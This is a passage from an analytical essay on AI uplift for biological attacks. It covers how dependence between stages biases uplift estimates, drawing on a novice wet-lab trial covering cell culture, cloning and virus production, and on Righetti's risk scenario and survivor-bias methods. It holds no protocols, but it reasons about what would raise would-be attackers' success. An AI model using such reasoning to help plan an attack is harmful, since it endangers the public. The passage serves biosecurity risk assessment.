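The 128 people with full attendance came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions (anyone who finished all five tasks early would also have qualified). The other 25 had four passes at cell culture, none at cloning and one at virus production. Leaving them out raises the expected number of people passing the last two tasks from 3.8 to 4.4 and lowers the dependence factor from 2.3 to 2.0. Nine or more would then pass both by chance about 1 time in 90. Dropping out therefore explains part of the dependence but probably not most of it.

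Whether to exclude people who dropped out depends on the purpose of the estimate. Including them can obscure whether laboratory skills go together. But an estimate of an attack pathway needs to account for giving up, because an actor who gives up also fails at every later stage. The higher figure, which includes the dropouts, is therefore more relevant to attack pathways, though people who leave a paid study may have little in common with people who abandon an attack.

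### Explanations other than skill

Tasks can be dependent because passing one helps with the next, even without lasting differences between people. Passing the cloning task gave participants little direct help with virus production, because Active Site supplied the starting materials and participants didn't need their own cloning results. But working through one difficult task may have taught a person habits that helped with the other.

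The time limit could also have linked the tasks. In the internet group, the median time to pass cell culture was 45 days, which left about a week for virus production. A participant who was lucky early on had more time and attempts left for later tasks. But hours spent on cloning were not available for other tasks, which would make success at one task go with failure at another. The trial does not show which effect was stronger, and both would be weaker for an actor without a deadline.

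Cell culture may also explain much of the link between the other two tasks. The published totals do not show how many of the 26 people who passed cloning had also passed cell culture. If all of them had, independence between the other two tasks would predict 6.2 completers among the people who passed cell culture, and chance would produce nine or more about one time in ten. The two tasks would still be dependent in the population as a whole, because cell culture would have separated the people who could pass cloning from those who could not. But once an analyst knew that someone had passed cell culture, learning that they had also passed cloning might not change the estimate of their chance of passing the remaining task much.

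This matters when analysts adjust estimates for several stages in a row. The first difficult stage may remove most of the weak actors. If it does, each later adjustment should be smaller than one based on the average for everyone who started. Each participant's results on all three tasks would show whether this happened in the trial.

### Models with a term for each person's skill

Hong and colleagues also fitted statistical models to all five tasks. One kind of model had a separate success rate for each task in each group, which was the same for everyone in the group. Another added a term for each participant, so that someone could be better or worse than average at all the tasks.

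They compared the models with a cross-validated log score, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from the rest of the data. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual results, so scores closer to zero are better. The best model with individual skill scored −309.0, and the best without it scored −362.7.

The trial has 765 results, five for each of 153 people. The improvement amounts to a rise in the model's typical probability for the actual result from about 62% to 67%. This gain is modest for a single prediction, as one would expect if luck also matters a great deal, but over hundreds of results it is strong evidence that results from the same person resemble one another.

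Besides skill, the term for each participant captures dropping out and some of the effect of having to pass one task before trying another. Among the 128 people with full attendance, the score rose from −305.9 to −269.7, and the typical probability from 62% to 66%. The improvement per result is about a fifth smaller than in the full group, which again suggests that dropping out explains some but not most of the dependence.

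These models use all 765 results, so they depend much less on the nine completers than the earlier comparison does. They show that including some lasting difference between people improves predictions on average across the five tasks, but not that this difference matters equally at every task or would matter at a stage outside a laboratory.

### Which traits predicted success

A term for each participant does not explain why some people do better. Hong and colleagues tested several possible predictors of success at cell culture. Nonverbal reasoning, measured with a standard puzzle test, had an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). At that ratio, if a person with an average score had a 50% chance of success, a person scoring one standard deviation higher would have a 66% chance. Prior biology experience had almost no effect, with an odds ratio of 1.02 (interval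 0.72 to 1.43).

Active Site excluded anyone with much experience, and the average participant scored about 5 out of 30 on its experience questionnaire. The result for experience therefore compares people who had done almost nothing with people who had done slightly more. It does not show that trained biologists would do no better than novices.

The reasoning test has a similar problem. Only 127 people took it, at the end of the trial, so scores are missing for many of those who left early. The people who took it averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the general population's average. If the trial had included people with a wider range of scores, reasoning would probably have explained more of the variation in success.

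Even so, reasoning ability seems too weak to explain the dependence by itself. If it had the same odds ratio of 1.91 at both cloning and virus production, and average success rates were near those in the trial, the dependence factor for the two tasks would be about 1.3. A single normally distributed trait would need an odds ratio of about 5 per standard deviation at both tasks to produce the observed factor of 2.3. Other traits, such as patience, manual skill or care in keeping records, may explain the rest, or the true factor may be near the lower end of its range.

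Skill at using AI might be another shared factor in the AI group. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had a researcher on the trial, points out that such trials measure both a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded clearly predicted success at cell culture, so if skill matters, it is not simply a matter of using AI more.

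The quality of the AI's advice may matter more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If bad advice reached people at random, success would depend more on luck and the correlation between success on different tasks would be weaker, but the correlation would be stronger if some people were consistently better at noticing bad advice. Newer models in the reanalysis gave more accurate advice, so either effect may be smaller now than it was in 2025.

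### The correlation assumed in advance

To decide how many participants to recruit for the trial, Active Site had assumed that people without AI would have a 53% chance of passing cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. If the stages were independent, the chance of passing all three would be 13.0%. Active Site had also allowed for some dependence by assuming a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production.

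The formula for two correlated stages gives

0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.321

Multiplying this by the 58.5% for cloning, which the researchers treated as independent of the other two, gives 18.8%. The assumed correlation implies a dependence factor of 1.44. For the AI group, the same calculation raises the expected completion rate from 31.2% to 39.4%, slightly below the 40.4% in the trial's published plan.

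The completion rate in the internet group was about a third of the planned 18.8% because the planners were much too optimistic about two of the tasks. Their assumed rate for cell culture was close to the truth, but only 18% of the group passed cloning and only 12% passed virus production. With those rates and no dependence between tasks, the completion rate would have been 1.2%. If anything, the planners assumed too little dependence, since they assumed none between cloning and virus production.

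The trial also illustrates how a correlation matters more when stages are harder. In the internet group, the correlation between success at cloning and success at virus production was about 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.40 the plan assumed for the other pair. But it corresponds to a dependence factor of 3.0, compared with 1.44 in the plan.

### From volunteers to attackers

Persistence probably creates more dependence between stages among attackers than it did among the trial's participants, because it varies more among attackers. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. People attempting an attack have no such schedule, and Righetti's figures on persistence suggest that most give up within three months.

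Money could not be a shared factor either, because Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. The participants were also fairly similar in age and education, so the results would not show some of the differences in a broader population.

But the trial may show more dependence than exists among people who make a serious attempt, because if only capable people try, they may differ little in ability. An analyst who has divided actors by training, as Righetti did, needs only the dependence that remains within each group. The trial is a fairly good match for that, since its participants had similar training and their successes still went together.

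The trial provides no evidence about the link between laboratory and operational success, which Righetti's increase from 20% to 50% concerns. Both of the trial's tasks were laboratory tasks in the same building, and staying undetected probably depends on different skills. The trial's dependence factor of 2.3 therefore doesn't confirm the factor of 2.5 implied by Righetti's increase, although the two are close. One would expect a weaker link between less similar stages, unless persistence or general ability matters more than specific skill.

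Even the link between the separate tasks and a complete laboratory project is a matter of judgement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most thought success in the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with success at a complete project lasting several months. However, the median respondent had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the tasks, and the virologists had predicted 30% and 40%. These predictions were badly wrong, so the respondents may also have misjudged how well the tasks predict success at a harder project.

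The respondents thought novice success was less strongly connected to the risk of an actual outbreak. When they assumed that 50% of participants completed the core tasks instead of 5%, a tenfold increase, their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%. This is reasonable because the forecast also covered accidents and attacks by trained people, whose likelihood depends little on what novices can do.

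The uncertainty grows quickly if an analyst extends the result to more stages. Suppose each of four stages has an average success rate of 16%, about the average for cloning and virus production in the trial. If ability follows a beta distribution and the dependence factor for two stages is 2.3, the factor for all four is about 27. If the two-stage factor is instead 1.4 or 3.3, the ends of the rough interval, the four-stage factor is about 5 or about 65. So even if the trial's population were the right one, the trial would leave the four-stage estimate uncertain by a factor of 13, though it would still give some reason to reject a dependence factor of 1.

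### Why other studies add little

No later trial seems to have taken a large group of people through several laboratory stages. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study with only ten novices. With so few people, one unusually able participant could make the stages look strongly dependent on one another.

Because of how it allocated tasks, the largest computer-based study of novices cannot show how strongly stage successes go together. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

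The study had two cohorts. The 47 people with science and programming backgrounds worked on the long coding and problem-solving tasks. Each typically did one task, with or without AI. Researchers can use this design to estimate the effect of AI on each task, but they can't tell whether people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at another.

The other cohort had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who each did several written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, serving as their own comparison. Their results could show whether some people did consistently better, after adjusting for the effect of AI. But the sample was small, and participants answered separate questions rather than working through the stages of one project. The two cohorts also did different kinds of task, so the study can't link skill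 at written questions to skill at coding.

OpenAI's earlier study is better suited to the question in one respect. All 100 participants did all five written tasks, so their individual scores could show whether people who planned one stage well also planned the others well. But even a strong correlation would apply only to written answers, and people who write good plans may not be the ones who can carry them out.

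Laboratory trials are scarce partly because they take a lot of work. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR thinks staffing is a bigger obstacle than money and suggests running such trials about every six months. Until that happens, the cheapest way to learn more about dependence is to analyse the existing results person by person. A table showing how many participants passed each combination of the five tasks would cost almost nothing to produce and would be enough to calculate every conditional stage probability in the trial.

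## How dependence changes estimates of AI uplift

Ignoring dependence usually makes the estimated chance of completing a pathway too low. An uplift ratio compares the estimates with and without AI, so the error cancels if both are too low by the same factor. Whether it cancels depends on which actors AI helps most.

### Which actors' gains count

Let *b* be one actor's chance of passing all the stages without AI, and let *u* be that actor's own uplift ratio, so that the chance with AI is *u* × *b*. For the whole population,

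pathway uplift = (average of *u* × *b*) / (average of *b*)

This is an average of the individual ratios in which each actor's weight is their chance of success without AI. In the earlier population of strong and weak actors, a strong actor has a 0.512 chance of passing all three stages and a weak one has a 0.001 chance. Each strong actor therefore counts 512 times as much as each weak one. Weak actors make up 90% of the population but have less than 2% of the weight. (An actor with no chance at all without AI has no ratio, so an analyst has to add any such actor's gain separately.)

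The same algebra works for a single stage, except that each actor is weighted by its chance of passing that stage. A strong actor gets only eight times the weight of a weak one, and weak actors together have 53% of the total weight. Multiplying the stage uplifts therefore gives weak actors far too much influence on the result.

The weights stop mattering if AI multiplies everyone's chance at a given stage by the same factor. Multiplying the stage uplifts is then exact, however strongly stage successes go together. In other cases the error depends on how AI changes the dependence factor. Each pathway probability is the product of the average stage probabilities times a dependence factor, so dividing one by the other gives

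true uplift = product of stage uplifts × (dependence factor with AI / dependence factor without AI)

Multiplying stage success rates overstates the uplift ratio if weak actors gain proportionally more from AI, because actors become more alike and the dependence factor falls. It understates the ratio if strong actors gain proportionally more.

AI can multiply every actor's chance of success by the same factor only if that factor is small, because a probability can't exceed 1. A strong actor with a 0.8 chance of success at each stage can improve by a factor of at most 1.25 per stage, or 1.95 over three stages, while a weak actor with a 0.1 chance can improve by up to a factor of ten per stage. So an AI that greatly raises the average success rate at a stage must help weak actors proportionally more than strong ones.

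### The worked example with AI

The table shows the same population with AI added. In each row, AI has the same effect at all three stages. The "multiplied" columns show what an analyst would get by multiplying the average stage probabilities. Changes are in percentage points.

| Effect of AI at each stage | Multiplied uplift | True uplift | Multiplied change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
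| Everyone's chance rises by an eighth | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Only weak actors gain (0.1 to 0.2) | 3.6 | 1.12 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Only strong actors gain (0.8 to 0.9) | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Everyone's odds of success double | 3.3 | 1.45 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Everyone's chance of failure halves | 41 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

In the first row, the analyst's ratio is exact, but both probabilities are too low by a factor of 10.6, so the change in percentage points is too small by the same factor.

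In the second row, the average chance of success at each stage rises from 17% to 26%, an uplift of 1.53. Multiplying that uplift across the three stages gives 3.6. A weak actor's chance of finishing rises eightfold, but only from 0.1% to 0.8%, and almost all the successes still come from strong actors, whom AI has not helped. To double the pathway probability by helping only weak actors, AI would have to raise their chance of success at each stage from 10% to about 39%.

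In the third row, the error is in the opposite direction, and the uplift estimated from stage averages is too low. Few actors are strong, so helping them barely changes the averages, but they account for nearly all the successes.

The last two rows are probably more realistic, since in them AI helps everyone and nobody's chance exceeds 100%. Multiplying overstates the ratio by a factor of about two in one and nearly ten in the other. It gives a change in percentage points that is less than half the true value when the odds double, and slightly too large when the chance of failure halves. Neglecting dependence therefore tends to overstate the ratio when AI helps a lot, but it can overstate or understate the change in percentage points.

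Correcting only the baseline for dependence can make the estimate of AI's effect worse. Suppose an analyst has a good estimate of the pathway probability without AI, 5.2%, and multiplies it by the stage uplifts from the second row. The result is 18.6%, but the true figure with AI is 5.8%. Starting from the uncorrected 0.5% would have given 1.8%, which is also wrong but implies a smaller error in the effect of AI.

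### The ratios in the laboratory trial

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the ratio of the AI group's success to the internet group's was 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for cloning and 1.54 for virus production, the three core tasks. The product of the unrounded ratios is 1.62. The observed ratio for completing all three tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Part of the gap comes from counting the AI group's advantage at cell culture twice. The ratio of 1.54 for virus production already includes that advantage, because participants had to succeed at cell culture first. If that rule had no exceptions, an analyst should multiply only the ratios for cloning and virus production, which gives 1.30.

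The remaining difference, between 1.30 and 0.79, corresponds under the formula above to a drop in the dependence factor for the last two tasks from 3.0 without AI to 1.8 with it. One would expect this drop if AI mainly helped weaker participants, who passed one more task but still failed another.

Chance explains it just as well. If the true ratio were 1.30, four or fewer of the nine completers would be in the AI group about a third of the time, and even if it were 1.62, about 22% of the time. With one more completer in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the observed ratio would have been 1.23. The multiplied ratio is also imprecise. Its interval is roughly 0.6 to 4.7 if the three task estimates are treated as independent, and probably wider because the same people did all three tasks.

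The statistical model with a term for each participant's skill gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the model has an AI effect for each task that does not vary with skill. It assumes the same proportional change in everyone's odds, as in the fourth row of the table, so it cannot show whether weaker or stronger participants gained more. The ratio is probably close to 1.30 by coincidence.

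The same model predicts a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an upper limit of 2.62. Multiplying those figures across three tasks in a row would give 2.9, with an upper limit of 18. The model's own estimate for the three-task sequence does not support numbers that large.

### Newly able actors in Righetti's scenario

Righetti's AI scenario illustrates the weighting across groups. It raises the rate of laboratory success from 20% to 40% among biology PhDs, from 1% to 11% among STEM graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. It also doubles the rate of intent in the last two groups. The table combines these changes with the scenario's central rates. Its shares differ slightly from those given earlier because the source uses slightly different rates in different places.

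| Group | Share of capable attempts without AI | Factor by which they rise | Contribution to overall factor | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 74% | 2 | 1.5 | 21% |
| STEM graduates | 19% | 22 | 4.2 | 60% |
| Others | 6% | 20 | 1.3 | 18% |

The contributions add up to 7.0, which matches the published sevenfold rise in risk, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. At the same rates, the number of people who could pass both stages rises ninefold and average intent doubles. Multiplying these two increases gives a factor of 18, which is too high because AI gives the least help to the people most likely to try. But the same shortcut understates the absolute increase, giving 2.5 extra capable attempts per century compared with 4.9 when each group has its own rates.

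In the median estimates of the experts who reviewed the model, risk also rose by a smaller factor than the number of capable people. The number of capable people rose nearly fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, while the yearly risk of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%.

The mix of graduates who succeed in the laboratory also changes. If their success rate rises from 1% to 11%, ten in every eleven who succeed could not have done so before. Righetti raises operational success from 20% to 50% because the original 1% were probably unusually able or determined, but this reasoning applies much less to the newly successful graduates.

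The effect of AI's laboratory help depends on which graduates it enables to pass the laboratory stage. If they are a random selection of the remaining graduates, about 20% of them would pass the operational stage without further help, and the rate for the whole 11% who could then pass the laboratory stage would be 22%. If they are the next most able, the earlier model with normally distributed scores puts the rate for the whole 11% at about 38%. Laboratory help alone would then multiply the number of graduates who could pass both stages by 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, rather than by 11.

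Righetti acknowledges this problem in a footnote, explaining that the scenario leaves operational success unchanged because AI's help with operations "roughly cancels" the loss of selection for ability. To restore a 50% rate, AI would have to raise the newly able graduates' operational success from about 20% in the random case, or from 37% in the other. The increase from 37% seems plausible for an AI that gives good operational advice, but the increase from 20% would take a great deal of help.

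The scenario's threshold for such advice requires attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. Nobody has shown how a plan's score translates into a chance of carrying it out, so the threshold is not enough to estimate how much such advice would raise that chance.

The cancellation is much easier to defend with the 26% in the source's tables than with 50%, because AI can remove less dependence when there is less to begin with. If the original 1% had only a 26% chance of success, adding a random selection of graduates would lower the rate to 20%.

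The appendix that defines the laboratory trial does not mention operational success, but it makes an assumption about persistence. Participants have three months, a $100,000 budget and a financial incentive to succeed. The comparison group also has AI systems of about 2023 quality, so the 10-point gain is relative to those systems, not to the internet alone. The scenario then adds all 10 points to the success rate of all graduates who might try, although Righetti estimates that most of them would not keep going for three months.

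Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to the laboratory success rate of everyone who lasts at least three months and nothing for those who give up sooner. With the persistence figures given earlier, the overall laboratory success rate would rise from about 1% to 4.2%, rather than to 11%. Graduates' contribution to the overall factor would fall from 4.2 to 1.6, and the factor itself from 7.0 to 4.4. AI might also shorten the work enough for less patient people to finish, or encourage them to continue by showing early progress. Either effect would raise these figures, but a trial that pays people to stay for three months would not measure it.

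### Who gains from advice

Since the direction of the error depends on who gains from AI, the most useful evidence would show its effect separately for more and less capable people. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences, but only in the cell culture task, because too few participants passed the others.

The study found no clear sign that AI's effect varied with reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier experience of AI. For each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability, AI's effect on the odds of success changed by a factor of 0.94 (interval 0.39 to 2.27). The factors were 0.68 for biology experience and 0.57 for experience with AI. All three estimates weakly suggest that people with less ability or experience gained more from AI, but every interval includes both no difference and large differences.

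Even a true factor of 1 would not mean that everyone's chance of success rose by the same ratio. The pass counts for cell culture imply that AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. That would raise a 40% chance to 54%, a ratio of 1.36, but an 80% chance to only 88%, a ratio of 1.10. A test for differences in how much AI multiplies the odds can therefore find none even when weaker people gain by a larger ratio, which makes multiplication overstate uplift.

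When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in cloning. In that task, 22 people with AI reached the intermediate milestone, compared with 18 without it, but only 12 of the 22 passed, compared with 14 of the 18. AI may have helped weaker people reach the milestone but not finish the task. It may also have given bad advice about the final steps. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

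There are also reasons to expect the opposite pattern. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use AI better than novices because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that, for the same reason, people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. If so, the largest ratios would be in the middle of the ability range. The review adds that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less when uplift is measured as a ratio but more when it is measured in percentage points. These are arguments about who should benefit, and the review offers no trial comparing the groups directly.

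The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* is too small to be strong evidence, but it illustrates how dropout affects stage ratios. On the first attempt, four of five novices without AI passed day one, one of those four passed day two, and that person also passed day three. With AI, all five passed day one, three passed day two, and all three passed day three. The daily ratios of pass rates with AI to those without are 1.25, 2.4 and 1.0. They multiply to exactly the overall ratio of 3.0 because each day's rates include only people who passed the previous day. But the day-two ratio therefore compares all five people in the AI group with only the four who remained in the other. If the person who dropped out was the weakest, 2.4 understates how much AI would have helped the same people.

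Second attempts narrowed the gap. Four of the five people with AI eventually finished. The paper reports that three of the five without AI did too, but its account of the second attempts adds up to two, so the ratio falls from 3.0 to either 1.3 or 2.0. One would expect this if persistence can partly replace help from AI. If it can, the most persistent actors, who account for most successes today, would gain the least from AI. However, laboratory staff helped anyone who got stuck, and a sample of ten people is too small to establish that persistence has this effect.

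### AI that does the work itself

A user who gets only advice from AI must still carry out each stage, but the user's skill may matter much less if AI does the work. The best evidence so far comes from computer tasks, where an AI system can often produce the entire answer.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. AI systems working alone often did better than novices using AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 0.49, novices using AI scored 0.25, and experts scored 0.33. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, which suggests that users' own judgment often lowered their scores on these tasks.

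On some tasks, users with AI still did better than AI alone. On a very difficult general exam, novices with AI scored 0.28, while the best AI system alone scored 0.21. In a long virology exercise, AI made no clear difference to scores (0.53 with it and 0.58 without). Zhang and colleagues think this was because every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, people who can find such information themselves have less to gain from AI. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that exercise.

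If everyone submits the AI's answer at a stage, everyone has the same chance of passing it, so the stage no longer separates strong actors from weak ones. The next table shows how the worked example would change if AI carried out some of the three stages with a 90% chance of success for any user.

| Stages AI carries out | Pathway probability | True uplift | Multiplied uplift | Weak actors' share of successes |
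|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| One | 6.6% | 1.3 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Two | 13.8% | 2.6 | 28 | 53% |
| All three | 72.9% | 14 | 148 | 90% |

Automating the first stage adds little to the probability of success, because most weak actors still fail at the other two. Automating the third adds 59 percentage points. By then the dependence factor with AI is 1, so multiplying the stage probabilities gives the correct probability with AI. The ratio calculated this way is still ten times too high, because the multiplied probability without AI is too low. An analyst who extrapolated from the small effect of automating the first stage would badly underestimate the effect of automating the last.

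AI has begun to move from computer tasks to physical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which scripts written by an AI model successfully directed a liquid-handling robot; a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people did by hand; and junior researchers who completed gene-editing experiments planned by an AI system. These demonstrations took place in equipped laboratories, and they do not show how much a novice's skill would matter when something went wrong or the robot could not do part of the work.

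The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that weak actors can use the automation as easily as strong ones, but some actors are strong partly because they have money and organisation. If only strong actors could obtain the robots, automating all three stages would raise the pathway probability from 5.2% to 7.4%, a 1.42-fold uplift instead of a 14-fold one.

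## What trials can show about later stages

A trial of AI assistance randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start, but they may differ systematically by the second stage. If AI helps some weaker people pass the first stage, the people who reach the second stage with AI are weaker on average than those who reach it without AI. Comparing their success rates at that stage then mixes the effect of AI with the difference in ability.

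Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each group, drawn from the earlier population of strong and weak actors. One in ten is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.8, and the rest pass each stage with probability 0.1. AI raises the weak actors' chance of passing the first stage to 0.3 and has no effect on anyone at the second.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people who pass the first stage | 80 | 80 |
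| Weak people who pass the first stage | 90 | 270 |
| Strong share of those entering the second stage | 47% | 23% |
| People who pass the second stage | 73 | 91 |
| Success rate among those who enter it | 43% | 26% |

AI appears to lower the success rate at the second stage even though it has no effect there. The same can happen when AI helps. If it also added 10 percentage points to everyone's chance at the second stage, the success rate with AI would be 36%, still below the 43% without it.

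The 43% and 26% are still correct conditional probabilities for the second stage. Multiplying each by the same group's first-stage rate gives the true completion rate, which is 17% × 43% = 7.3% without AI and 35% × 26% = 9.1% with AI. It is a mistake, however, to treat the gap between 43% and 26% as the effect of AI at the second stage, or to use one group's rate for the other. Combining the 35% with the 43% would give 15% rather than 9.1%. A conditional probability measured with one AI system can therefore go out of date when a newer system improves only at an earlier stage.

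The size of the bias depends on how much AI changes who passes the earlier stage. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, assuming nobody skipped the cell culture prerequisite, 21% of those who passed it without AI also passed virus production, compared with 26% of those who passed it with AI, a ratio of 1.23. If the underlying scores for the two tasks have a correlation of 0.45, the earlier estimate for cloning and virus production, the AI group's rate would have been about 19% even if AI had no effect on virus production. Using that rate as the baseline raises the ratio to 1.39. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty due to chance, since the 95% interval for the uncorrected ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. The correction would be much larger in Righetti's AI scenario, where far more graduates pass the laboratory stage.

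### Frailty and schooling

Demographers have studied the same effect in death rates. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their capacity for a long life. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors at each age are hardier than the original group. Vaupel and colleagues found that standard methods, which ignore this, underestimate how fast individuals age and overestimate how much health and safety measures could lengthen life.

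Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example that is close to AI help at an early stage. A population is half frail and half robust, and better medicine halves everyone's death rate before age 24. More of the frail then survive to 24. With the example's death rates, they make up 38% of survivors instead of 27%, and the death rate just after 24 is about 11% higher than it would have been. Nobody's own risk at that age has changed, but doctors who treat older people appear to be getting worse results.

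Vaupel and Yashin warn that randomisation, "the statistician's traditional source of comfort and security", does not prevent this. They describe a treatment that helps only frail people, by a constant amount. As frail people die in both groups, the measured benefit shrinks towards zero, and an experimenter might conclude that the treatment wears off. If the death rates are constant, the treated survivors eventually die at a higher rate than the untreated ones, because more of them are frail. The bias can go the other way if everyone faces the same risk but only some people respond to the treatment. Responders then make up a growing share of the treated survivors, and the treatment appears to become more effective.

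Sociologists ran into this problem in research on schooling. Around 1980 Robert Mare proposed treating education as a series of transitions, such as from elementary school to high school and from high school to college. *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions* explains that Mare modeled each transition using only people who had completed the previous one. Studies using this model usually found that family background mattered less at later transitions.

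Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, argued that the usual interpretation of this pattern depends on arbitrary assumptions about distributions, and that a simpler model could explain the same data. Their criticism concerned unmeasured traits, such as ability and motivation. *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models* (Holm and Jæger, 2008) explains how these traits distort the results. Children of highly educated parents mostly reach high school whatever their ability, while children of less educated parents who get there tend to be unusually able or motivated. This offsets part of their disadvantage at the next transition, so background appears to matter less than it does. Access to AI in a trial corresponds to having educated parents, because it lets people pass the first stage with less ability than they would otherwise have needed.

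Holm and Jæger also describe a bias in the opposite direction. People who pass a transition are more alike in their unmeasured traits, which inflates the coefficients in the statistical models researchers normally use. Analysts usually can't separate the two biases.

Holm and Jæger tested this with data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands. When they made no assumptions about the form of the relationship, the data fitted both a declining and a constant effect of background. A standard model showed a decline, as did one that allowed unmeasured traits to be correlated across transitions, but the samples were too small to estimate that correlation well. When the researchers pooled three of the countries and used differences in national transition rates to help identify the correlation, the effect of background was largely constant. *Values and limitations of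 statistical models* (2011) concludes more generally that every statistical solution needs additional data or assumptions.

A trial can create the additional data. Researchers could give a random half of the participants extra coaching for the first stage only, then compare the second-stage success rates of the coached and uncoached people who passed the first. If the coaching doesn't help at the second stage, any drop in the success rate shows how much weaker the additional entrants are. The drop from 43% to 26% in the example would then be a useful measure of dependence between the stages.

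### People who would reach the stage either way

Another remedy is to compare only people who would reach the second stage both with and without AI. James Robins proposed this kind of comparison for survivors in 1986, according to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016). In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin developed it into a general method called principal stratification, which sorts people by what would happen to them under each treatment. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) calls the four groups always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors. In a trial of AI, these are people who would reach the second stage either way, only with AI, only without it, or not at all.

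Treatment cannot change which group a person belongs to. A comparison within one group therefore measures the effect of treatment on that group, as *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) points out.

But nobody can observe these groups directly, because each participant works either with AI or without it. The table shows two ways to divide the 1,000 people in the example. One assumes that AI never makes anyone fail the first stage, and the other assumes that a person's luck with AI is unrelated to their luck without it.

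| Result at the first stage | AI never causes a failure | Unrelated luck |
|---|---|---|
| Pass either way | 170 | 91 |
| Pass only with AI | 180 | 259 |
| Pass only without AI | 0 | 79 |
| Fail either way | 650 | 571 |

In both columns, 170 people pass without AI and 350 pass with it, so the first-stage results cannot show which column is right. The people who would pass either way have a 43% success rate at the second stage in one column and 59% in the other. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that randomisation shows how many people pass under each treatment but not how many would pass under both.

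Researchers can still put limits on the answer, and *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) derives them for always-survivors and the other groups. If AI never causes a failure at the first stage, 170 of the 350 people who pass with AI are always-survivors, who would also have passed without it. Their success rate at the second stage with AI could be anywhere from zero, if the other 180 people account for all 91 successes, to 54%, if the always-survivors do. Their rate without AI is 43%, so the trial is consistent with AI moderately raising their success rate or reducing it to zero.

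It is reasonable to assume also that people who needed AI to pass the first stage are no better at the second than people who did not need it. This raises the lower limit from zero to 26%. Under the same two assumptions, the ratio for virus production in the trial by Hong and colleagues would be between 1.23 and 1.54, before allowing for chance. Without the assumption about second-stage ability, it would be between 0.39 and 1.54. Even the assumption that AI never caused a failure is doubtful in that trial, because the models often gave participants incorrect advice.

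The comparison also leaves out people who can reach the second stage only with AI, and they may account for most of the additional risk. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) cautions that always-survivors (here, people who would reach a given stage with or without AI) may not be typical of the people who entered a trial, and that the group can change as the trial continues. In the example, if AI never causes a failure, 47% of the always-survivors at the second stage are strong, compared with 88% at a third stage.

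A simpler option is to count everyone who never reaches the second stage as having failed it. This compares 73 with 91 successes out of 1,000, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio is a valid measure of AI's effect on both stages together, but it does not show at which stage AI helped.

In a trial of skills, researchers can let people who failed the first stage attempt the second. This is an advantage over medical trials, where researchers cannot measure the later health of patients who have died.

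### Four trial designs

Researchers have several ways to choose who attempts the second stage. The table shows the results that four designs would produce in the example, ignoring chance variation. When a design tests the stages separately, the completion rate is the product of the two success rates.

| Design | Second-stage success without AI | Second-stage success with AI | Completion without AI | Completion with AI |
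|---|---|---|---|---|
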